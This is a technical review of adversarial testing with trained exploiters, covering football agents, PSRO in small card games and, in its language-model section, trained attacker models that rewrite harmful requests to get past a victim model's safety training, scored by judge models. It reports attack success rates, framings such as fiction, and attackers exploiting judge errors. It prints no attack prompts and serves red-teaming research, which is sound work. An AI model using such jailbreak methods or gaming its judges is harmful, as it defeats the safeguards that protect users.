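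Recordings of the worst situations showed that TiZero makes recognizable mistakes.

- It passes to teammates who are clearly offside, which gives the other team a free kick.
- It sometimes shoots into its own goal without being under pressure.
- Its defenders always sprint and try to block opponents instead of tackling, so an opponent who walks slowly with the ball can get past three of them.
- It shoots from narrow angles when it could first move to a better position.
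- It keeps the ball when a teammate has a better chance to score.

The cells were labelled in advance, but Samvelyan and colleagues recognized these weaknesses by watching the games. Regret was usually similar in neighbouring cells, so 160 full cells do not mean 160 different weaknesses. The ball's position served only to spread the search across the whole pitch.

MADRID varies starting situations and uses existing opponents, so it doesn't show that anyone could exploit TiZero in a full match. An opponent would first have to bring about the situation, which may be difficult against a good team. The gift exploiter had the same problem with the 2022 KataGo network, which misjudged the exploiter's positions but never lost to it. But MADRID can reveal weaknesses that an exploiter would miss because it couldn't reach the right position. A tester could turn one of these situations into a lower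 bound for the whole game by training an exploiter that starts there and then moving its starting point back towards the kick-off.

An archive can also hold opponents. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) evolve both sides of simple games, including one where a fast cat that turns slowly chases a slower but more agile mouse. The original rule sorted cats by what happened in a game, which is unreliable because the mouse affects that too. Treating two cats as different if they found different mice hard to catch worked better. With this rule, for each mouse in the final tournament, a typical set of cats included at least one that could catch it. With the original rule, some mice escaped every cat in the set.

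### Attacking and defending exploiters

Named categories have also been used to train football agents. In *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe a league in which some exploiters can earn rewards for attacking play, which tests the main agent's defence, and others for defensive play, which tests its attack. They didn't compare this league with one that used ordinary exploiters, so it is unclear how much dividing the exploiters this way helped.

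Their earlier experiments show how a named objective can fail. They trained several populations of agents with different rewards, such as one for staying close to opponents, hoping for different styles of play. When they included the simulator's built-in bot among the opponents, every reward led to the same style. All the players moved into the bot's half, caught its attackers offside, then charged at its goal. This tactic worked very well because the bot often fails to recognize offside positions. Agents that started to defend properly began losing to the bot again.

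Song and colleagues got more variety after they removed the bot and added strong agents from other populations. They also found it easier to teach a style through the choice of opponent than through the reward. Agents rewarded for passing made many pointless passes, but agents rewarded only for goals learned to pass well when their opponent pressed them closely. An exploiter has to play its victim, so its style can't be taught by choosing a different opponent. If the victim has one weakness that is very easy to exploit, exploiters with different rewards may all use it unless those rewards are strong enough to rule it out.

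### What the names leave out

Named categories make results easier to use. If a car crashes in 90% of tests when it changes lanes to the left, an engineer knows which maneuver to investigate, can collect similar cases for training, and can run the same test after a repair. An overall crash rate doesn't help with any of these tasks. It is still only a reasonable guess that named categories lead to better repairs, because neither Qiu and colleagues nor Samvelyan and colleagues retrained their victim agents on the failures they found.

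However, a list of categories contains only what its author thought of, and it may divide failures too coarsely. D3QN's crash between two cars and a crash caused by badly timed merging can both count as lane-change accidents, though they may need different fixes. Before 2022, a list of ways to beat KataGo would probably not have included scattering stones around the board until the program passed. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* makes a similar criticism of driving tests based on predefined threats, and proposes using a language model to infer new threats from traffic rules and records of real accidents. This should produce a longer list, but the records mostly describe human mistakes, and a trained agent may make others.

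Names are probably best used to spread out part of the search while leaving the rest open. A tester could train one adversary for each named accident and another that is rewarded for any accident that is the victim's fault and isn't on the list. If that last adversary finds something, the list needs a new entry. It is also worth training an adversary rewarded for every accident that is the victim's fault, listed or not, because it may cause the most accidents overall, as VDARS may have done at the roundabout.

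## Small card and board games: rewarding exploiters for being different

A tester can also reward an exploiter for being different without specifying kinds of failure in advance. This requires a general measure of difference, and with a poor measure the tester will reward differences that don't matter. Researchers have compared several measures in small games such as Leduc poker, where they can calculate exploitability exactly and check whether the extra variety helped.

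Most of these exploiters are added to a growing set of strategies that is meant to play well as a whole, rather than used to test a finished agent.

### Building a set of strategies

The usual method is policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. In their survey *Policy Space Response Oracles*, Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) trace it to double oracle, a 2003 algorithm for planning against an adversary. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, which also described the swap test on Laser Tag, turned double oracle into PSRO by allowing learned exploiters in place of exact best responses. The method works as follows:

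1. Give each player a small set of strategies, perhaps only one.
2. Play every strategy in one set against every strategy in the other, and record the average results in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which each player picks a strategy from their set, and solve it. The solution gives each player a mixture, meaning a probability for each strategy.
4. Freeze the mixtures and train an exploiter against each one.
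5. Add the exploiters to the sets and return to step 2.

If both players have the same options, they can share one set, and each exploiter joins the set it has just learned to beat. Suppose the set in rock-paper-scissors starts with only rock. The first exploiter plays paper. In the small game between rock and paper, the solution is always to play paper, so the next exploiter plays scissors. With all three moves in the set, the solution is to play each a third of the time. No exploiter can beat that, so the process ends.

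With exact best responses, this process reaches perfect play in any finite game, but it may have to add every strategy in the game first. Much of the research on PSRO is therefore about getting close to perfect play with fewer additions, and one way to do this is to reward exploiters for being different.

### The best mixture a set can form

The solution of the small game can be more exploitable than another mixture of the same strategies. If the set contains only rock and paper, the solution is to always play paper, which loses every game to scissors and so has an exploitability of 1. If you instead play rock a third of the time and paper the rest, a best response wins only 1/3 on average.

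Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, call this lower figure the population exploitability of the set. When one set A serves both players, it is

PE(A) = min E(m), with the minimum taken over every mixture m of the strategies in A,

where E(m) is the exploitability of m. When the players have separate sets, Yao and colleagues average over the two. In the rock-paper-scissors example, population exploitability falls from 1 to 1/3 to 0 as the set grows, while the exploitability of the small game's solution stays at 1 until the last step. Population exploitability can never rise when a strategy joins the set, because all the old mixtures are still available.

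Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) had earlier proposed an equivalent measure in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*. In their rock-paper-scissors example, one player has all three moves and the opponent has only rock. The solution to this small game is to play paper every time, although the player already has every move needed for perfect play in the full game.

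### Rewards for unusual results and unusual behaviour

Liu, Jia and colleagues add two rewards to the exploiter's reward for winning, one based on its results and the other on its behaviour.

The payoff reward is the squared distance from the exploiter's row in the results table to the nearest mixture of existing rows. Suppose a set has two strategies, with results of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) against two opponents. A new strategy that scores (0, 0) gets no reward, because mixing the existing strategies equally gives the same results. Strategies that score (1, 1) and (−1, −1) would each get a reward of 2, even though the second loses to both opponents.

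Yao and colleagues point out that this can encourage exploiters to lose on purpose. Liu, Jia and colleagues try to limit the problem by training each exploiter without the payoff reward before adding it.

The exploiter receives the behaviour reward for taking actions, or reaching situations, that are rare when the current mixtures play each other. Liu, Jia and colleagues can't count these directly in a large game, so they train a network on familiar situations and actions to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The trained network makes larger errors on unfamiliar cases, so the size of its error serves as the reward.

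Rewards for being different have more often been based on payoffs than on behaviour. Of the six diversity measures the survey compares, four use payoffs and two use behaviour.

### Why a wider spread of results may not help

Yao and colleagues prove that widening the range of payoff rows a set can produce is neither necessary nor sufficient for lowering its population exploitability. In their counterexample, an extended version of rock-paper-scissors, one player has the three ordinary moves and the other also has an improved version of each, which beats the ordinary version and otherwise gets the usual results.

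The player with improved moves has three strategies and is considering two additions. The opponent so far has only rock, paper and an equal mixture of the two.

| Strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the set: scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| In the set: improved rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| In the set: improved paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate: improved scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
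| Candidate: half rock, half improved rock | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

Against rock and paper, improved scissors gets the same results as ordinary scissors, so its payoff reward is zero. The rock mixture earns a reward only because it does worse. Its results against rock and paper total −0.5, while every strategy in the set totals at least 0.

Improved scissors is still the useful addition. The best mixture of the original three strategies guarantees an average of 0.2 against any opponent. With improved scissors in the set, the player can use the three improved moves equally often and guarantee 0.33, which is perfect play. Adding the rock mixture instead leaves the guarantee at 0.2, because improved rock, which the player already has, does at least as well as the mixture against every move.

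The payoff reward doesn't capture the advantage of improved scissors because that advantage appears only against scissors, which the opponent's set doesn't yet contain. Any measure based on results against known opponents has the same limitation.

### Distance from everything the set can imitate

Yao and colleagues instead reward an exploiter for behaving in ways that the set couldn't reproduce by mixing its strategies. Their exploiter e, trained against the opponent's current mixture m, maximises

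u(e, m) + λ · min D(e, h), with the minimum taken over every mixture h of the exploiter's own set.

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities of e and h in the situations that e reaches. An exploiter that only switches at random between existing strategies earns no bonus, but improved scissors earns one because no existing strategy could play it.

Finding the closest mixture exactly would be slow, so Yao and colleagues sample some mixtures and use the smallest distance they find. In Leduc poker, calculating the bonus took about 8% of the computing time.

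They argue that a set able to imitate more policies has a lower population exploitability. But the only guarantee is that it won't be higher, which is true after any addition. In their own counterexample, the original set couldn't imitate the half-and-half rock mixture either, so adding that mixture would also earn the new bonus, even though it leaves population exploitability unchanged.

Yao and colleagues also prove that, with exact training, their method can't stall before the set contains perfect play. Plain PSRO has the same guarantee, but at least one payoff-based method doesn't. This is a reason to prefer their bonus to some payoff-based rewards, but it doesn't show that their bonus is better than using no bonus.

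### How much the rewards helped

Liu, Jia and colleagues tested their rewards in a game where players choose points on a plane with several hills, and the hills beat one another in cycles. Plain PSRO's solution had an exploitability of 0.547. A variant that trains several exploiters in parallel cut this to 0.132 without any reward for being different. Adding the behaviour reward raised exploitability to 0.411, while adding the payoff reward gave 0.138 and adding both gave 0.133.

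The behaviour reward looks much less harmful when each set is judged by its best mixture. Against the strongest opponents in the test, population exploitability was about 0.125 with neither reward, 0.126 with the behaviour reward alone and 0.122 with both. The set trained with the behaviour reward could evidently play about as well as the others, but solving its small game produced a bad mixture. Using both rewards helped a little, though far less than parallel training had.

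Yao and colleagues got a much larger improvement from their bonus in a version of this game with seven hills. Without the bonus, exploiters got stuck and left some hills unexplored, and the solution's exploitability was 0.409. With a bonus weight of 2, exploitability fell to 0.017. Increasing the weight to 50 raised it to 0.082.

The weight mattered in Leduc poker too.

| Weight on the bonus | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
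|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability in Leduc poker | 0.590 | 0.403 | 0.356 | 0.398 | 0.412 | 0.664 |

A moderate bonus cut exploitability by 40%, but a weight of 5 gave a worse result than no bonus. The λN limit on the loss a novelty reward can cause gives no protection here, because Kullback–Leibler divergence has no maximum.

The third main test was Goofspiel, in which players bid cards from identical hands to win prize cards. Any predictable bidder is easy to beat. In the 13-card game, a player who always bids the card equal to the prize loses 78 to 13 to an opponent who bids one higher each time and loses only the king. With eight cards, the agent trained with the bonus from Yao and colleagues won 58% of games against the agent trained with plain PSRO, and 63% and 64% against the agents from two other variants.

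Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later used this bonus for Leduc poker in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, but left it out of their method for Goofspiel because it had no positive effect there. They suggest that something specific to the game may explain this.

Their main change was to cap the number of strategies in the set and drop a weak one whenever a new one joined. In Leduc poker, this gave lower exploitability than letting the set grow without limit. They explain that each exploiter trains for a fixed number of games, so a larger set leaves fewer games against each opponent. Robots that trained against many adversaries may have had a similar problem.

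Even the successful results don't show that using a set of strategies is the best way to solve these games. Rudolph and colleagues compared methods over more than 7,000 training runs and found that double oracle methods, which include PSRO, did no better than general-purpose policy gradient methods such as PPO.

### Choosing exploiters by what they add

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, select new strategies by their effect on population exploitability instead of by how different they are. In each round, Global PSRO trains 16 candidate exploiters. One trains against the solution of the small game, and the others train against random mixtures of the strategies in the set. A single network plays all 16 and takes the opposing mixture as an input, which keeps the computation needed to train them together manageable.

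The method then estimates the set's population exploitability with each candidate added and keeps the candidate that gives the lowest estimate. The estimate requires training another exploiter against the set's best mixture, and that exploiter also joins the set.

Zhang and colleagues compared Global PSRO with Yao and colleagues' method, giving each the same number of game steps. Global PSRO's total included the steps it spent estimating population exploitability. Global PSRO ended with lower population exploitability across the games they tested.

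Zhang and colleagues' results for 13-card Goofspiel also show what the diversity bonus adds to plain PSRO. They tried four rules for choosing which mixture each exploiter attacks. One uses the solution of the small game, PRD keeps a minimum probability on every strategy, AlphaRank weights strategies by how they fare in long-run competition, and the last weights them all equally. The table gives estimated population exploitability halfway through training and at the end.

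| Mixture under attack | Halfway, no bonus | Halfway, bonus | End, no bonus | End, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution of the small game | 0.284 | 0.335 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| PRD | 0.498 | 0.562 | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| AlphaRank | 0.188 | 0.251 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Equal weights | 0.277 | 0.281 | 0.230 | 0.149 |

Global PSRO reached 0.056 halfway and 0.046 at the end, well below every figure in the table.

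The bonus gave no advantage halfway through under any of the four rules, but by the end it was ahead under three of them. Each figure averages only four runs, and several of the gaps are within the variation between runs. Still, the pattern makes sense if unusual strategies hurt performance at first and become useful only once the set contains enough others to combine them with. In that case, a short experiment could underestimate the benefit of a diversity bonus.

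Zhang and colleagues also added the diversity bonus to Global PSRO, giving each candidate a random weight between 0 and 0.1. The bonus helped most in Leduc poker, and its gains in other games were smaller or inconsistent.

Two further tests help explain why Global PSRO does well. In one, Zhang and colleagues trained only the candidate that attacks the small game's solution. In the other, they trained all the candidates but picked one at random. These changes hurt performance more than any others they tried, so the method evidently needs both a varied group of candidates and a way to tell which one is useful.

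They also prove that choosing the mixture under attack using only results within the set can be very inefficient. For any such rule, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches perfect play or has to add every strategy first. In some of these games, a different choice of mixtures would reach perfect play in a few steps. As with improved scissors, the results within the set give no information about untried strategies.

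### Ten responses to a moving opponent

*ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) uses several exploiters without rewarding them for being different. One of its two methods trains a single strategy for each player, along with ten candidate best responses. At every step, the program finds the best of the ten and adjusts the opponent's strategy to do better against it.

At first, only the best response learned from each step. In some games, one response stayed ahead from the start, so the other nine never improved and the population was no better than a single exploiter. Martin and Sandholm fixed this by letting all ten learn, with weights ranging by rank from 10 for the best response down to 1 for the worst.

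They tested the method on two- and three-player Kuhn poker, a very small card game, and on several simpler games. It converged on perfect play faster than earlier gradient methods, and it also converged in three-player matching pennies, where those methods diverged.

The ten responses help here because the strategy they attack keeps changing. If that strategy moves from favouring rock to favouring paper, a lone exploiter has to learn a new response, whereas one of the ten may already have it. A tester attacking a frozen victim can't benefit in this way, because the victim's strategy stays fixed.

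### From a set that plays to a set that tests

All these studies score a set, or a strategy trained against one, by how well it plays. They don't measure how well the exploiters in a set would test one fixed victim. Suppose a victim always plays rock. An exploiter that always plays paper wins every game, which shows that the victim is as exploitable as possible. The paper exploiter is itself equally exploitable. Adding rock and scissors to the set would cut its population exploitability from 1 to 0 without revealing anything more about the victim.

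The payoff reward is especially unsuited to testing a single victim, because each exploiter's row then has only one entry. If earlier exploiters win 40% and 75% of games, mixtures of them can produce any win rate in between. A new exploiter would earn the payoff reward only by winning more than 75%, which the ordinary reward already encourages, or less than 40%, which doesn't help the tester.

Splitting the results by opening would make the payoff reward more useful. An exploiter that wins mainly after one opening would count as different from one that wins mainly after another, and a switching exploiter could combine the two. But an exploiter that loses after both openings would also count as different, so the tester would still have to check that the new results are better after at least one opening.

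The bonus from Yao and colleagues suits a fixed victim better. It doesn't reward mixing old exploits at random, which can't raise the lower bound anyway, but it rewards any new behaviour, even if that behaviour doesn't affect the victim. A blocker could get the bonus by learning to confuse the runner with its legs in a different position, without exposing a new weakness.

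## Language models: keeping trained attackers from repeating themselves

In red teaming, testers search for inputs that make a language model misbehave. One way is to train a second language model, called the attacker, as an exploiter. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to try to get past the victim's safety training. The victim replies, and a third model, the judge, decides whether the reply is harmful. If the attacker also gets a bonus for novelty, it can earn that bonus just by rewording an attack it has already used.

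An attacker rewarded only for success tends to increase its success rate, the counterpart of an exploiter's winnings, but its attacks on the victim also tend to become more alike, so its coverage probably shrinks.

### Success rises while variety falls

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a victim together and found that the attacker came to rely on a narrow set of framings. They tried methods that keep the attacker's word-by-word choices more random, but these didn't make the attacks more varied.

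Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the effect in three runs with different seeds. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each request, and each attack has a reward r of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then gives each attack the weight

A = (r − m)/s,

where m is the mean reward of the 16 attacks and s is their standard deviation. A positive weight makes the attack more likely in future, and a negative weight makes it less likely. If four of the 16 succeed, each success gets a weight of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A lone success gets nearly 4. The formula takes no account of whether the successes resemble one another, so an attacker that has found one attack that works loses nothing by repeating it.

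To measure variety, Tava converts each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. He averages the distances between the embeddings of attacks written for the same request, then divides by the average for the untrained attacker. A score of 1 means the attacks are as varied as the untrained attacker's. The table shows the results after 24 updates of the attacker, with success measured against the original victim.

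| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack succeeds, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First attack succeeds, after training | 73% | 58% | 81% |
| Diversity after training | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Successes framed as fiction or a hypothetical | 79% | 63% | 32% |

The last row comes from automatic labels. It suggests that attackers trained from different seeds can learn different mixtures of attacks, so pooling the three attackers might recover some of the lost variety.

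The narrowing took time to appear. In two runs, diversity rose at first, reaching 1.66 in one after the second update. It first fell below 0.75 after 10 to 12 updates and sometimes recovered. The first three consecutive checks clearly below 0.75 began at update 20 or 22. A tester who stopped after a few updates could therefore conclude that reinforcement learning had made the attacker more varied.

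Some of the decline is due to longer attacks, whose embeddings tend to be closer together. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final scores were 0.67 to 0.72.

### Freezing the victim doesn't prevent it

The victim in these three runs also kept learning, so the attacker might have used fewer kinds of attack because the victim had learned to resist the others. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this by freezing the victim in one run and letting it learn in another. In a third run, the victim learned but the attacker had half the usual learning rate.

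| | Learning victim | Frozen victim | Learning victim, slower attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| Diversity after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| First update with diversity below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attacks that succeed after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker's range of attacks also narrowed against the frozen victim, which is the case that matters for testing a finished model. Tava concludes that a learning victim delays the narrowing by about six updates but doesn't prevent it.

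The evidence for a delay is weak because each setting had only one run. The first two runs already differed by 0.16 after two updates, before either victim had changed. In the earlier study, the attackers also faced a learning victim, and their scores first fell below 0.75 at about the same time as those of the attacker facing the frozen victim here. But after 12 updates they were still more varied than that attacker, with scores of 0.70 to 0.76.

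The lower learning rate seems mainly to have slowed the attacker. When 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, the slower attacker's diversity averaged 0.75, compared with 0.93 for the ordinary attacker facing a learning victim.

By the end of the frozen run, 80% to 92% of the attacks written in training began with the same four words. The attacker had almost stopped writing attacks with other openings, even though these still succeeded 47% of the time over the last six updates, compared with 60% for the most common opening. In the final tests of all three runs, at least one attack in eight succeeded for every request, so counting the requests with at least one success couldn't reveal the loss of variety.

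Tava traces the repetition to the reward. In every update he examined, successful attacks were closer together than attacks in general, so training that favours success also favours similarity. This explanation is plausible, but none of his runs tested it directly by changing the reward.

### Rewarding novelty

The obvious change is to add a novelty reward. Hong and colleagues did this in 2024 in a method called curiosity-driven red teaming, and Beutel and colleagues rewarded attacks for differing from past attempts the same year. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, describe two common measures of novelty. One counts how many short word sequences an attack shares with earlier ones. The other uses embeddings and gives attack x the score

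−Σ cos(x, x′), summed over earlier attacks x′,

where cos(x, x′) is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

A novelty reward can greatly reduce an attacker's success rate while adding little variety. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained one attacker with PPO alone and another with PPO and a curiosity reward. They grouped the successful attacks by embedding similarity and counted the groups. With the curiosity reward, the success rate fell from 92% to 37%, while the number of groups rose only from 3 to 4, a difference well within the variation between runs.

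Novelty rewards have worked better elsewhere, but not reliably. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to write attacks for any harmful goal described to it. Each training prompt also suggests a specific example of the goal and a way to disguise the request. These suggestions resemble ROA-Star's assigned strategies and add variety before any novelty reward is applied.

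Without a novelty reward, the selected attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goal used in training, compared with 34% for the untrained model. On unseen goals, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the untrained model. An attacker trained against a different victim reached 38% on unseen goals, although it had done worse in the tests used for selection.

Padmakumar and colleagues then rewarded attacks that differed from a fixed collection written by the untrained model. In one setting, the attacker did slightly worse on familiar goals but better on unseen ones, and its successful attacks became more varied. In the setting that had produced the best attacker without the novelty reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals. The settings differed in the victim and the length of training, and each result comes from a single run,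 so the cause of the collapse is unclear. Novelty had the same weight as the other reward throughout, and a smaller weight might have prevented the collapse.

An attacker could also earn this novelty reward repeatedly by writing the same unusual attack every time, because the reward compares each attack with the fixed collection and not with the attacker's other recent attacks.

### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

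A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, avoids the need for a separate novelty reward by changing the goal of training. Instead of looking for the attack with the highest reward, the attacker learns to write each attack y with probability

π(y) = R(y)/Z,

where R(y) is the judge's score for the victim's reply, from 0 to 1, and Z is the sum of R over every possible attack. Suppose there are only three attacks, with rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. An ordinary learner can earn the maximum by always using the first. A perfectly trained GFlowNet uses them 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% of the time.

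Nobody can calculate Z for real text, because there are far too many possible attacks. The standard method learns an estimate of Z alongside the attacker, and a bad estimate can make training unstable and push the attacker back to a few attacks. Kwon and colleagues remove Z by comparing attacks in pairs. For attacks y₁ and y₂, training minimises

[log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁)/R(y₂))]².

If the first attack has a reward of 0.9 and the second 0.3, the error is zero only when the attacker is three times as likely to write the first. Z would divide both probabilities, so it cancels. Kwon and colleagues prove that reducing this error to zero for every pair gives the same ideal attacker as the original method, provided every attack has a positive reward and some chance of appearing.

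Two filters deal with unreliable rewards. One ignores pairs whose rewards are almost equal, because the difference may be noise. The other gives no reward to attacks containing very improbable words, because the judge often gives gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3. Without any restriction on gibberish, the attacker wrote gibberish and found no successful attacks. With only the gibberish filter, the original GFlowNet found 67 distinct attacks and pairwise training found 108. Pairwise training with both filters found 121.

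The main comparison gave each method 1,024 attacks against a small Qwen model. The figures are averages over three trials.

| Method | Success rate | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker shown examples | 2.5% | 21 |
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with curiosity reward | 36.8% | 4 |
| Original GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
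| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 |

Stable-GFlowNet found about as many successful attacks as PPO, but they were far more varied. Its 950 successes fell into 134 groups, compared with three groups for PPO's roughly 940. Rainbow Teaming keeps an archive of prompts and uses an existing language model to rewrite them, so it doesn't train an attacker.

Jailbreak-R1 is a larger attacker that its developers trained against other victims. It had only about 75 successes, almost all of them distinct. Its count of distinct successes would probably grow quickly with more attempts, whereas PPO's would hardly change, so the ranking depends on how many attacks each method is allowed.

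Sampling attacks in proportion to reward doesn't guarantee a high success rate. If one attack has a reward of 1 and a hundred others have a reward of 0.01, a perfectly trained GFlowNet uses the poor ones in half its attempts. A tester can limit this by raising every reward to a power above 1, so that good attacks are sampled more often, but this reduces variety.

### An archive and several attackers

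Wang and colleagues define variety by the kind of harm and the style of attack instead of by embeddings. They cross 14 kinds of harm, such as fraud or privacy violations, with 11 styles, such as role play or technical language, to make a grid of 154 cells. They archive the most harmful attacks found for each cell.

Four attackers share the work. Each is responsible for some of the styles, and before each attack the program tells it which style and kind of harm to aim for. Its reward is

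P(intended harm) × P(intended style) × R,

where judge models estimate all three numbers. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 and the harm score R is 0.7, the reward is about 0.5. Every 400 training steps, the program reassigns the styles so that each attacker gets ones it already tends to produce.

Wang and colleagues report the share of cells filled and the sum of each filled cell's highest harm score, both averaged over five seeds for the trained methods. They do not report a plain success rate. The table shows the share of cells filled, followed by a rough average strength, which is the sum divided by the number of filled cells.

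| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60%, 0.56 | 69%, 0.49 | 73%, 0.71 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58%, 0.72 | 58%, 0.72 | 68%, 0.78 |
| GFlowNet | 74%, 0.70 | 75%, 0.67 | 80%, 0.82 |
| Archive and four attackers | 96%, 0.69 | 98%, 0.62 | 98%, 0.86 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning again made the attacks stronger while covering fewer cells. The archive with four attackers filled almost the whole grid, and most of its advantage came from filling more cells rather than from stronger attacks. A filled cell doesn't always contain a successful attack, because the archive keeps a weak attack when it has found nothing better for that cell. When a different model labelled the styles, the combined scores fell slightly, but the ranking of the three trained methods stayed the same.

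Part of the gain came from labelling the training examples with their harm and style. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an attacker on such examples, and before any reinforcement learning it filled 75% to 83% of the grid, at least as much as the trained GFlowNet attacker.

In a smaller test on three other victims, the researchers added the parts one at a time. Several attackers with no archive or assigned cells already covered more than a single GFlowNet attacker did with the same number of evaluations. Adding the archive helped further, and so did assigning cells to the attackers. This is fairly direct evidence that a population of attackers increases coverage even when its members have the same objective. The exact number of attackers seems less important, since against Gemma-2-9B, two attackers filled 96% of the grid, while four and eight each filled 98%.

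*DACE* (Yu, Wen et al., 2026) uses a similar grid of 120 cells to reward novelty in a single attacker that trains alongside its victim. An attack earns the full novelty reward if it falls in the least-used cell, and little or nothing if it falls in a common one. Failed attacks earn half as much. Rewording an old attack therefore doesn't help unless it moves the attack to another cell. With this reward, recent attacks covered 89% of the grid by step 100 and all of it by step 200, compared with about 35% throughout training without it.

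The DACE attacker's average success rate against four victims it hadn't trained with also rose, from 63% at step 150 to 68% at step 300. The rate for an attacker from MAGIC, an earlier method with no reward for covering the grid, fell from 44% to 14%, below the 33% of an untrained attacker. The novelty reward is only one possible explanation for this difference, because the two methods also differ in other ways, and Yu and colleagues measured how removing the reward affected the victim's robustness, not the attacker's success.

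Counting filled cells also exaggerates how varied DACE's attacks were. In the last 15 training steps, they reached 88% of the grid and MAGIC's reached 46%, but DACE used many of its cells very rarely. The entropy was 3.46 for DACE's attacks, equivalent to using 32 cells equally often, and 3.38 for MAGIC's, equivalent to using 29.

### When a judge model keeps the score

Training an attacker against a frozen language model is much like training an exploiter in a game, since both learners face a one-player problem and can settle on the first strategy that works. Scoring is less certain with language models, because a judge model can be wrong about whether a reply is harmful, whereas the rules of Go determine who won. An attacker's success rate is therefore a lower bound on how often the victim can give replies that the judge calls harmful, which may differ from how often it can give harmful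 replies.

The choice of judge can make a large difference to the measured rate of harmful replies. On 2,000 disguised harmful requests, one DACE victim gave harmful replies 6.8% of the time according to the judge used in its training, but 25.7% of the time according to two other judges. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the near-zero rates in their main results are an artefact of using the training judge. An attacker can likewise learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, so testers should rescore the final attacks with a judge that wasn't used in training.

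Simple programs can make mistakes too. The program that Padmakumar and colleagues used to detect malware missed code in some programming languages. It also counted some replies as successes even though the victim had refused the request and supplied only related code.

Language models also have no equivalent of the value of a game, w, because there is no agreed standard of perfect play. A victim that refused every request would defeat every attacker, but it would be useless. A tester therefore can't calculate exploitability by subtracting w from an attacker's success rate. A partial remedy is to check whether the victim still answers harmless requests, as Tava did when the victim was learning.

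Different measures of variety can also give different results for the same attacks. In Tava's second study, the average overlap in three-word sequences hardly changed, while diversity measured by embeddings fell by almost half. A novelty reward based on three-word overlap would therefore have done little to stop that drop in diversity.

Embeddings can also overstate diversity, because one trick applied to two unrelated topics may count as two distinct attacks. Some of Stable-GFlowNet's 134 groups may therefore exploit the same weakness. Filling 150 cells of a grid doesn't establish 150 weaknesses either. Wang and colleagues note that a style that works for one kind of harm usually transfers easily to others, so the attacks in a whole row may exploit the same flaw.

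Kwon and colleagues provide better evidence that their method, Stable-GFlowNet, found more weaknesses, because they also tested each method's attacks on a victim trained to refuse the other's. Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded 22.5% of the time against the victim trained to refuse the original GFlowNet's attacks, while the original GFlowNet succeeded only 0.03% of the time in the reverse test. The 0.03% rate could also result from a victim that had learned to refuse almost everything, so a test like this should check whether the victim still answers harmless requests.

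## When two exploits count as one weakness

Counting weaknesses requires a rule for deciding when two exploits count as one weakness, and different rules can give very different counts. Software testers face the same problem with fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of random inputs to another program to make it crash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) describes many runs of two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, against the utility cxxfilt. The runs found about 57,000 crashes that were "unique" by AFL's own rule, but nine bugs caused nearly all of them.

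AFL counts a crash as new if the program took a step that it hadn't taken in any earlier crash, or skipped one that it had taken in all of them. A bug that inputs can reach by several routes therefore counts several times. The rule also distorted the comparison between AFL and AFLFast, which found far more unique crashes but only slightly more bugs per run. The difference in bugs could be due to chance.

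### Four tests that leave the victim unchanged

A person can watch the games and describe how each exploiter wins, as Samvelyan and colleagues did with TiZero's mistakes in football. This shows whether two exploits look different to someone who understands the game. A person can also test a description by following it. In Go, an expert working with Wang and colleagues learned the cyclic attack from the exploiter's game records and carried it out without a computer's help, so the exploit was a general strategy and not one particular sequence of moves. But a person's grouping may not predict whether a victim that learns to resist one exploit will also resist another. People see the cyclic variants as one trick, but KataGo could learn to resist one and still lose to another.

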